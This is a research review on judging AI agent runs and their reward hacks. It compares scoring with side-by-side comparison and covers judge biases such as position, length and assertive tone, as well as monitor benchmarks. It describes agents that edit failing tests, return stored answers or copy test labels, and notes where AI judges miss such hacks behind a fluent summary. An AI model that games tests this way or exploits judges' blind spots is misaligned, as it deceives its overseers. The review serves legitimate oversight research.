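| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons built from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
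| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner's standard | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, adjusted and averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Seventeen marks, averaged | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Comparisons built from marks predicted the other results about as well as the comparisons judges actually made. Benton and Gallacher conclude that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other". The judges had marked this paper before and the examiners who did the marking had not, so inexperience among the judges can't explain why their comparisons predicted no better.

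Direct comparison did help in most of Shah and colleagues' tasks, perhaps because casual workers use numbers less consistently than trained examiners with a 40-point mark scheme. The type of task may matter too. The one exception was judging advertising taglines, which is probably more like judging essays than comparing the sizes of circles is.

Each comparison was quicker than marking an essay, but the whole exercise took longer. Judges needed 3.5 minutes to compare a pair, or 1.75 minutes per essay, while marking took about 7 minutes per essay. But each essay was compared so many times that the exercise took longer than triple marking, and it predicted other results only about as well as double marking. The marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, so the claim about efficiency is weaker than the claim that the two methods judged equally well.

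Anyone testing comparison on agent runs should therefore test it against several separate scores per run, adjusted for each judge's leniency and averaged. If twelve comparisons per run are more reliable than a single score, the gain may come from judging each run twelve times.

### Long papers and quick decisions

Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, tested adaptive comparison on texts that take longer to read than a 500-word essay: 107 exam papers from two law courses at a Norwegian university. Nine examiners made 90 comparisons each. The SSR was 0.89 for climate law and 0.85 for tax law. More than nine in ten papers came within one grade of their original mark, but fewer than half received the same grade.

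Some of the examiners cannot have read the papers properly. In climate law, where answers were 1,000 to 3,000 words long, two of the five examiners had median times of 18 to 24 seconds per comparison. To read even two of the shortest papers in that time, they would have had to read about 5,000 words a minute. Several examiners admitted in a survey that they had read only parts of the papers. In tax law, where examiners had to write a short reason for each decision, median times ranged from about 2 to 22 minutes. The tax law papers were also longer, so the requirement to give reasons may not explain the whole difference.

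When comparison and ordinary grading disagreed, comparison tended to favour papers that were well structured and easy to read. One tax law paper got an A by comparison and a C from its original examiner. Two reviewers who regraded it without seeing either result gave it a strong D and a weak C. They found its structure very clear but its legal reasoning superficial, and its best passages came at the beginning. The original grades are an imperfect standard, since a single examiner gave most of them. Still, the pattern fits what the examiners said about their own judging, and it would explain how a panel could be consistent but wrong because its members noticed the same surface features. *Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2026) proposes studying the method as decision-making by people with limited capacity who rely on shortcuts.

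The ranking also had to be converted into grades. For tax law, the course coordinator spent nearly ten hours rereading papers around possible grade boundaries, and the outcome was sensitive to where the boundaries fell. With every boundary moved two places in one direction, papers downgraded by comparison outnumbered those upgraded by 25 percentage points, while moving them two places in the other direction left upgrades ahead by 6 points. Overseers who need to certify agent runs would also have to set such boundaries.

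### Lawyers comparing AI drafts

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on AI-written legal work, using 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience as judges. The 30 tasks came from a collection that the legal AI company Harvey had built to resemble work at large law firms, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in a motion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts and was told to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness. This gave the drafts an intended order that the lawyers' judgments could be checked against.

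For each task, a lawyer saw three drafts, one at each level, and either compared them in pairs or scored all three against an expert-written rubric, which listed specific points that earn or lose marks.

| | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
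| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The two measures of accuracy look very different because only one pools the lawyers' judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. So 0.908 reflects what a large panel can do, and 66.9% is the better guide to how a single overseer would do. Two lawyers judging the same pair of levels on the same task made the same choice only 55% of the time, although they usually saw different drafts.

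Pooling did little to improve the rubric scores, which put any two levels in the right order on only 53% to 60% of tasks. The rubrics seem to have been poor at detecting these differences. When Yang and colleagues compared drafts from two levels on a single criterion, both drafts had earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. The better draft had earned more points roughly 13% to 14% of the time and fewer 11% of the time. They acknowledge that a different rubric might have done better. They also didn't ask any lawyers to give each draft a single overall score, so the experiment compares an overall impression of two drafts with a checklist applied to one, and it can't separate the effect of seeing two drafts from the effect of dropping the checklist.

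The most experienced lawyers gained the least from comparing. Those with 20 or more years of experience matched the intended order in 56% of comparisons and 51% of rubric judgments, while those with four to seven years matched it in 74% and 56%. The senior group was small, but its results raise the possibility that the order built into the prompts wasn't quite what experts mean by quality.

### How much of the advantage was length?

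The drafts at higher levels were also longer, so choosing the longer draft would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each "excellent" draft and had the model rewrite the other draft so that it was longer by about as much as it had been shorter. The excellent draft won 70.3% of these comparisons before the rewrite and 43.7% after it.

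To estimate the role of length, they assumed that being longer helps a draft as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. Call the length effect L and the effect of everything else Q, both in percentage points:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so length accounts for 13.3/20.3, or about 66%, of it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%. Under the model, the excellent draft would win 57% of the time if length were balanced.

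Yang and colleagues caution against reading all of the 66% as bias. A longer legal analysis may be more useful because it covers more exceptions, and rewriting a draft to a target length may have improved it in other ways. They also found no sign that a bigger difference in length made lawyers more likely to choose the better draft in the original pairs. But the result weakens the main comparison with rubrics. Nobody scored the lengthened drafts with a rubric, so it isn't known how much of the gap between the two methods would remain if length no longer indicated which draft was better.

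### The AI graders

Yang and colleagues gave the same work to eight AI graders, and all eight matched the intended order more often when comparing pieces than when grading each one alone. These are the results for five of them, with the lawyers' results for reference.

| Judge | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
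| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8's 89% could mean that it detected differences in quality that the lawyers missed, or that it favoured longer drafts more consistently, a known tendency in AI judges. The length-reversal test involved only people, so the results can't distinguish these explanations.

GPT-5.4 did worse than chance with the rubric, mostly because of the penalties. Better drafts earned more points on average (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 from the lowest level to the highest), but they also lost more for errors and irrelevant material (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the best drafts last. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4's average scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Much of its apparent weakness at absolute judgment therefore came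 from how the rubric added up the points, which the designers could change without using comparisons. Removing the penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results.

### From scripts and drafts to agent runs

The human evidence supports using comparison to rank agent runs by quality when several judges contribute and actually read the runs. The second condition is hard to meet, since examiners skimmed law papers of a few thousand words and the average run in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is many times longer. An AI judge can read a whole run, but a panel of AI judges is a poor substitute for 17 lawyers if the models make the same mistakes.

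These assessors were always asked which essay, portfolio or legal draft was better. They weren't looking for concealed misconduct, and the writers had no cheating to hide. Judges who read quickly might rank run 4 in the date-fixing example first if it had the most fluent summary of the eight, even though it rewrote the failing tests. The Norwegian examiners similarly gave an A to a law paper with superficial reasoning.

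Adding independent judges makes the majority less reliable if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. When the weaker drafts were longer, the lawyers preferred the excellent draft only 43.7% of the time. If 17 independent judges each had that chance of choosing correctly, the majority would be right only about 30% of the time. Similarly, if most overseers are more likely to be impressed by run 4's summary than to notice its edited tests, adding overseers makes the cheating run more likely to win.

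## Which biases does comparison remove, and which does it add?

People who score items one at a time often compare them anyway. In a laboratory task called absolute identification, a listener learns numbers for ten tones of different loudness, then hears one tone at a time and names its number. Most people start making mistakes when there are more than about six tones, and spacing the tones further apart helps surprisingly little. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), the psychologists Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater proposed that listeners judge how far each tone is from the one before and adjust their previous answer by that amount, rather than looking up each tone on a mental scale. If the last tone was a 6 and the new one seems two steps quieter, the answer is 4.

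Other psychologists doubt that these judgments are purely relative. But if graders' judgments are even partly relative, a run's score depends on which run the grader read before it.

### Scores that depend on the previous item

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number or item on a later estimate. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

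In grading, the previous item can pull the next score towards its own or push it away, which is the contrast effect that Thurstone described. Early experiments on essay marking mostly found contrast. Yigal Attali (2011) found the reverse among professional raters in a large testing programme, whose scores leaned towards the score they had just given, though less so after a longer interval. In the date-fixing example, run 5 could therefore gain or lose marks by coming after run 1, and it's hard to predict which.

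Comparison gives some protection against sequence effects, because a standard carried over from the last pair affects both runs in the next pair. An AI judge can avoid these effects more easily by reading each run in a fresh prompt, where no previous run can act as an anchor. Sequence effects are therefore a good reason for people to compare runs, but a weak one for AI judges, unless the judge grades several runs in one conversation.

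### Seeing one option or two

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered $24 and those shown the larger one offered $20.

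Hsee's explanation was that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. In joint evaluation, people see both options and give more weight to features that mean little in isolation.

For an overseer of agents, the number of files a run changed could be one of those features. Four changed files may look normal until the overseer sees that the other seven runs changed one each. But joint evaluation also draws attention to differences that don't matter. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later used the term "distinction bias" for people's tendency to overestimate how much a small difference between two options will matter when they see the options side by side. If two runs contain equally good code and one has a more confident summary, the overseer can only notice the difference between the summaries.

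### A third option can change the choice

Adding a third option can change which of the first two people choose, even if nobody would choose the third. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test for this decoy effect, from work by Joel Huber and colleagues in 1982. People choose between two options, each better in some respect, and then choose again with a third option, the decoy, added. The decoy is worse than one of the two in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect. People show the effect if they now tend to prefer the option that beats the decoy in every respect.

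In the date-fixing example, run 3 passes eight tests and is fast, while run 6 passes nine but is slow. An overseer could reasonably prefer either. Run 5 passes only seven. If it is about as fast as run 3, it is clearly worse than run 3 but not clearly worse than run 6, which is slower. Including run 5 could therefore make run 3 look better. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) cites a similar finding by Carsten Eickhoff that people rating search results judged an irrelevant document more relevant when a clearly worse one appeared beside it.

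The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the other runs in a set don't affect the relative chances of choosing run A or run B. The ratio of those chances is always e^(s_A − s_B), where s_A and s_B are the runs' scores. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, but AI judges violate it. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found decoy effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, although not for every job. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one of them. The two unchanged answers switched order in 7% to 17% of cases, more often when the replaced answer came first in the list.

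A newer test, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), found a different pattern when a model called Jev chose categories for customers' requests. Every added option changed the odds between the original two, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer reduced support for that answer instead of increasing it. Groups of agent runs often contain near-copies. If two runs cheat in almost the same way, they could split the judge's suspicion, and a judge allowed to name only one run could pick a third. Letting the judge name any number of runs, or comparing runs only in pairs, would avoid that problem.

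### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

The best evidence that comparison can add bias comes from the main experiments of Tripathi and colleagues. They used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that software could check, such as "reply in exactly three paragraphs". GPT-4 wrote answers that followed every rule, then rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges had to consider only whether an answer followed the rules, so the original and the rewrite should have tied. The judges scored answers individually from 1 to 7, and also compared each pair in both orders, with the option of declaring a tie.

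Another experiment used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from several models. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles, and asked the judge to choose again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

| Judge | Flips, scoring | Flips, comparing | Ties on matched answers, scoring | Ties on matched answers, comparing |
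|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped but only 9% of scores did, and the larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones. Some flips may have been reasonable, because MT-Bench has no objective answer key and rewriting an answer in an expert's style can improve it. But such improvements would affect both methods, so they don't obviously explain why comparisons flipped about four times as often.

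### How much does the coarse scale explain?

A scale that often gives ties also hides small biases. Suppose two answers each deserve a 5.1, but one has an assertive tone that adds 0.2 to the judge's impression of it. A judge who gives whole-number scores rates both answers 5, while a judge who compares them picks the assertive one. The bias is the same size in both cases. But if one answer really were better by 0.2, whole-number scores would hide that too.

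Real scores hide differences in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge assessed 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer alone and by comparing the two directly. Scoring produced ties in 59.8% of pairs and comparing in 3.9%. With ties broken at random, scoring picked the better answer 60.5% of the time and comparing 80.6%. It follows that when the scores differed, the better answer had the higher score about 76% of the time, so most of scoring's disadvantage came from ties.

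*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) showed that whole-number scores often hide a judge model's preference between two answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it gives one. If it gives 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the usual output is 7, but the average is 7.4. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs and those of a small Llama model in 35%. In about 70% of those ties, the answer with the higher average was the better one. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20%.

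Averaging also narrowed the gap between scoring and comparison. On the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-4o was 84.0% accurate with ordinary scores, 88.0% with averaged scores and 90.5% with averaged comparisons. The smaller models often did better when scoring, perhaps because a judge needs to be more capable to use two answers at once.

So some of the robustness that Tripathi and colleagues found may be insensitivity. How much is unclear, because they describe averaging scores but report exact ties in most matched pairs, which would be very unlikely with unrounded averages. If the flip rates also come from rounded scores, finer scores would probably flip more often.

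But rounding can't explain everything. In another of their tests, one answer followed all three formatting rules while the other broke some but sounded assertive. Scoring put the compliant answer first about as often as it did without the assertive tone, a result that ties couldn't have produced. Comparison became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules. This test is closer to the problem an overseer faces with run 4, where a confident summary accompanies a serious violation.

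### Judging each answer before comparing

One remedy is to have the judge analyse each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two using both analyses. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) tested this method, called PRePair, on pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Three of the judges are listed below.

| Judge | Scoring | Comparing | Comparing after separate analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
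| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% |

Separate analysis brought the weaker judges back to about the accuracy they had when scoring. Hiding the other answer mattered. GPT-4o mini was only 69% accurate when it wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in view. In the paper's other results, where comparing was already 5 to 17 points more accurate than scoring, separate analysis made little difference and sometimes reduced accuracy slightly.

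For long agent runs, separate notes would also make the comparison shorter. But a judge who reads run 4 alone may not think to note its edited test file. A comparison based only on the notes would then miss the edit, so the judge should keep access to the full runs.

### Are newer judges less distracted?

The gap between scoring and comparing in that table shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, which suggests that better judges are harder to distract. The judges Tripathi and colleagues used all date from 2024 and are far behind current models.

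The evidence on length is similar. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for wordy answers among cheap models but none among the leading ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning (at most 0.01). That is suspiciously low, since longer answers are sometimes better and chance alone would often produce correlations of about 0.02 in a sample of this size. JudgmentBench's length-reversal test involved only people, so the question isn't settled for long professional work.

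Other irrelevant features, such as language, still influence newer judges. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.1, to choose between a correct answer in one language and an incorrect answer in another. When the question was in English, most favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct, only partly because English text is more predictable to the models. Earlier studies found a similar bias in single scores, so comparison doesn't create it. The bias can't favour one run over another if both are in the same language, although the judges were still less accurate on pairs in Swahili and Yoruba.

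Comparison can also remove the disagreement between judges that comes from each judge's liking for particular systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated how reliably a single AI judge could rank AI systems with unlimited test questions. More questions can't correct for a judge's liking for a particular system, which capped reliability at between 0.80 and 0.93 for scores from current judges, depending on the benchmark. For comparisons against a fixed reference system, the cap was 0.99, and at least 0.95 when the oldest systems were excluded. The comparison test covered only eleven systems and four judges, and it measured agreement rather than accuracy.

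### Which run comes first

Comparison adds a bias toward whichever run comes first or second, which can't exist when a judge reads a single run. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct it. Only about 16% of the papers Anand audited controlled for order.

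Position bias varies greatly between models, and between tasks for the same model. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The models' extended reasoning was switched off, which might have changed the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points in that study, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it was strongly biased on summaries of news articles. Among 908 pairs where order affected its answer, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one.

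Position bias may be worse for long answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset when the order of the answers changed. Agent runs can be far longer, so a developer should measure position bias on actual runs rather than rely on figures from chat answers.

The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. If the first position is worth b points on the Bradley–Terry scale, the chance that run A beats run B when A comes first is

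P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b))

When A comes second, b changes sign. For two equal runs, the average over both orders is exactly 50%, so averaging removes the unfairness. It doesn't recover the information lost to the bias. Suppose A is one point better and b is 2. An unbiased judge would choose A 73% of the time. The biased judge chooses A 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, which averages to 61%. The better run is still chosen more often, but the overseer needs more comparisons to be sure which run is better.

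This loss may matter less than the flip rates suggest. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays that people had already rated. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict for 96% of the school-text pairs furthest apart in difficulty, but for 66% of the closest pairs. The small model Gemma 3 4B was consistent on 22% of all pairs, yet its final ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68. Mistakes on close pairs have little effect on a ranking because the two items belong near each other.

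The argument applies to ranking by quality but may fail when the concern is misconduct. A judge who ranks by apparent quality may see runs 1 and 7 as nearly equal, but ranking them in the wrong order would reward a cheat over an honest fix.

Rubric scoring also has a position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) varied the order of the possible scores and their descriptions in the judge's prompt. This changed which answer ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge. Some models favoured scores near the start of the list and others favoured scores near the end. Averaging over several random orders helped some judges, and for those, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

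### Repeated trials and ties

Judges can also reverse their verdicts when the evidence stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair, and the figure exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so some of these reversals reflect position bias rather than noise.

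A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. But repeating trials doesn't remove bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the most position bias and was also the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so more trials in the same order would only have made its biased verdicts look certain.

In Yagubyan's experiment, the judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10, so many of the winners had almost no advantage. Allowing ties lets a judge report this, but judges in the experiments of Tripathi and colleagues declared ties only 2% to 7% of the time, which shows that the option alone isn't enough and the procedure matters too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested whether five judges recognised equal answers. Under two prompting methods that let them decline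 to choose, they declined in 71% to 94% of cases, while a standard prompt forced them to choose.

More ties aren't always an improvement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) studies pairs in which one answer displays citations or other signs of verification. A tie means the judge has ignored those signs if the answers are otherwise equivalent, but if one is moderately better, it means the judge can no longer tell them apart. A developer who adds a tie option therefore needs test pairs of both kinds.

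### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A judge comparing runs in pairs may prefer run A to run B, B to C and C to A, which is called an intransitive preference or a cycle. This can't happen with separate scores, which always produce a consistent order, apart from ties.

Noise is one cause of cycles. If a judge tossed a coin for each of the three pairs in a triple, a quarter of the results would be cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent triples in 4% to 8% of cases with GPT-4 Turbo and 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was not far from guessing. Among later judges, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

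Cycles can also arise when every judge is consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters that also works for three of the date-fixing runs. Suppose three overseers have different priorities.

| Priority | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Run 2 | Run 6 | Run 3 |
| Readable code | Run 6 | Run 3 | Run 2 |
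| Candid report of remaining problems | Run 3 | Run 2 | Run 6 |

Run 2 beats run 6 by two votes to one, run 6 beats run 3, and run 3 beats run 2. A single judge can produce the same cycle by giving most weight to a different criterion in each pair.

Many reported inconsistencies are milder and involve ties. A judge may find A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. That is reasonable if the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that most of the inconsistencies in their data were of this kind. Brocai and Becker counted a pair as tied if the verdict changed with the order, and found that the rate of strict cycles was zero to one decimal place.

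*TrustJudge* reduces these ties by adding the judge's probabilities from both orders and choosing the most likely verdict, instead of recording a tie whenever the two verdicts differ. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of inconsistent sets of answers fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer.

Cycles matter most when an overseer compares every run with one reference run, because the ranking can then depend on the choice of reference. Xu, Ruis and colleagues saw this when they ranked 20 models. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. If each pair is judged in both orders, comparing eight runs with one another would take 56 judgments, while using one of the eight as the reference would take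 14.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes using cycles to find unreliable judgments and remove them before training. This works if the cycles come from noise, but in the example with three overseers, it would discard a real disagreement about what matters. Asking about one criterion at a time would keep that disagreement visible and stop a judge from letting a well-written summary make up for an edited test file.

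## Does seeing several runs together help overseers catch misbehaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from TRACE, a benchmark that Deshpande and colleagues built to test AI judges on clusters of coding runs. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% at detecting reward hacks when it saw one run at a time and 63% when it saw several. But the clusters mixed runs of different tasks, and the two conditions may have differed in more than the number of runs shown.

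### Inside the TRACE benchmark

Deshpande and colleagues listed 54 kinds of reward hack, from deleting a failing test to looking up the answer online. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent coding sessions, with tool outputs, in which an assistant commits one of them. They asked for hacks subtle enough that a reader would have to follow several turns to spot them. In one session, the assistant copies the correct labels from a test set into a model's predictions. They used a second prompt to generate honest sessions. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81%, leaving 517 sessions with an average of 26 messages each. 249 are benign and 268 contain at least one hack.

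The judges saw clusters of one, five or ten runs, in which 25%, 50% or 90% of the runs were benign. For each run, they had to say whether it contained a hack and describe what the agent did wrong. The detection score is a macro F1, which averages two F1 scores. The first measures how well the judge finds hacks:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed hacks)

The second applies the same formula to finding benign runs. A separate "match rate" measures whether the judge's description of a detected hack fits the hack's category.

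Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from clusters, improving by 34 points with ten runs. On single runs it had raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. The detailed results on cluster size concern the match rate, which was between 35% and 41% for all the models on single runs. It improved by about 35% with clusters of five, and by little more with ten. (Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-5.2 a match rate of 61% on single runs, which is outside that range.) Match rates also rose as the share of benign runs increased from 25% to 90%. These results are weaker evidence about whether models notice hacks than about whether they name them correctly.

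Some hacks stayed hard for the judges to catch in every setting. Judges matched 60% to 95% of mechanical hacks, such as edited tests, but at most 40% of hacks that depend on the purpose of a requirement. Human reviewers did well on both. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the same model several times, its verdicts on misuse of tools, one of the hard categories, agreed perfectly, so repeating a judgment wouldn't have exposed the problem.

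Some of these cases are hard because the rule is unclear. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild a program without looking up its source code, and one agent read the code of third-party libraries that happened to be on the machine. Five of nine AI judges called this cheating and four called it legitimate. Seeing other runs might show that the agent's approach was unusual, but not whether the rules allowed it.

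TRACE also counts some poor work as hacking, including excessive comments, copied blocks of code and unexplained numbers in a program. Deshpande and colleagues criticise judges for treating these as engineering deficiencies, but a developer looking for misconduct might agree with the judges.

### What could have produced the gain

TRACE copies GRPO's group size, but its clusters mix runs on different tasks. The researchers prompted Claude to choose its own domain and make each session distinctive, then shuffled the resulting runs into clusters. One cluster might include work on a payment system, a firmware bug and a genetics pipeline. The judges therefore couldn't notice, for example, that one agent edited a test file that seven others working on the same bug left alone. Comparing attempts at the same task might help more than TRACE's results suggest, but TRACE didn't test this.

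The prompt is another possible cause. The only one printed in the paper tells the judge to compare "multiple agent trajectories" and find "outliers". If judges received the same wording with a single run, the natural reply would be that nothing stood out, which would explain why Claude Opus 4.5 rarely flagged a run shown alone. In a cluster, "outliers" also implies that some runs are hacks and most are not, which is true when 90% of the runs are benign but not when only 25% are. So the benefit of a larger benign share may partly reflect a better fit between the prompt and the data.

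The runs are also synthetic. Claude wrote the hacked and honest sessions from different prompts, so the two sets may differ in tone or structure in ways unrelated to cheating. A judge that sees ten sessions would be more likely to notice such a pattern than a judge that sees one.

Finally, macro F1 depends on the share of hacks as well as on the judge. The table shows scores for three imaginary judges whose behaviour never changes.

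| Benign share | Catches 60% of hacks, wrongly flags 20% of benign runs | Tosses a coin | Never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% | 47% | 20% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 61% | 40% | 47% |

About half of TRACE is benign, so GPT-5.2's 45% on single runs is worse than a coin toss would score on the full set. The share of benign runs may also have differed between conditions. No judge scored above 63%, so if Claude Opus 4.5's 34-point gain refers to detection, it must have started at 29% or less. But a judge that raises no false alarms would score at least about 33% on the full set, because it would get that much for flagging nothing. Such a judge could score 29% only if hacks made up about 60% or more of the single runs.

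Judges also differ in how readily they flag. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gave three models the same 300 solutions to science problems and asked which had reached the answer by a shortcut. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, while Gemini flagged 26.4% and Claude 25.8%. On a benchmark where about half the runs are hacks, a judge that flags readily will outscore one that is equally good at distinguishing hacks from other runs but flags less often. Clusters may therefore have raised scores in TRACE mainly by making cautious judges flag more often. A developer could get the same effect by lowering the threshold for flagging single runs.

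### Newer judges do well on single runs

The single-run scores in TRACE (January 2026) also look low beside other results. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already found an AI judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming tasks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.951 for a judge reading single runs of command-line tasks, which means that the judge would rate a randomly chosen cheating run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one about 95% of the time.

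*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 51 mathematical problems. For each problem, the model wrote one honest program and one that hid a cheat, keeping the two similar in length and style. It then judged each program separately and classified all 102 correctly, in under 14 seconds each. The programs were short, and the judge had a list of the kinds of cheating to look for. Even so, the result leaves little room for comparison to help when a strong judge knows what to look for.

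Most recent work still gives judges one run at a time. In HackBench, part of *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a monitor has to identify the exact commands that constitute a hack in a single long trajectory. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has a judge score a single response from 0 to 10. The question about clusters in TRACE therefore remains open for current models, and long runs make it harder to test. Ten TRACE runs fit into 200,000 tokens, so the average run can't be much longer than 20,000 tokens. Eight runs of the average length in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would take about 920,000 tokens.

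### What a set of runs can reveal

Some evidence of cheating appears only when runs are compared. In the date-fixing example, runs 1 and 4 both pass all ten tests. Suppose an overseer gives both versions of the function the date "03/04/2025", which is in one of the tests. Run 1's version returns 3 April and run 4's returns 4 March. The same test can't accept both answers, so the two runs must have passed different tests. The overseer can infer, without reading either trajectory, that someone changed a test file.

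Run 7 passes the original tests by returning stored answers, so it agrees with run 1 on every date in those tests. Running both on a date that isn't in the tests would expose the difference. Software engineers call this method differential testing. They run several programs on the same input and investigate when the outputs differ. The method doesn't require a correct answer in advance, which is useful when nobody has written one.

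A contradiction shows that something is wrong and where the overseer should read, but not which run is at fault or whether the agent meant to deceive. Run 5, the honest failure, would also disagree with run 1. The overseer also cannot just trust the majority, because several agents may have taken the same shortcut.

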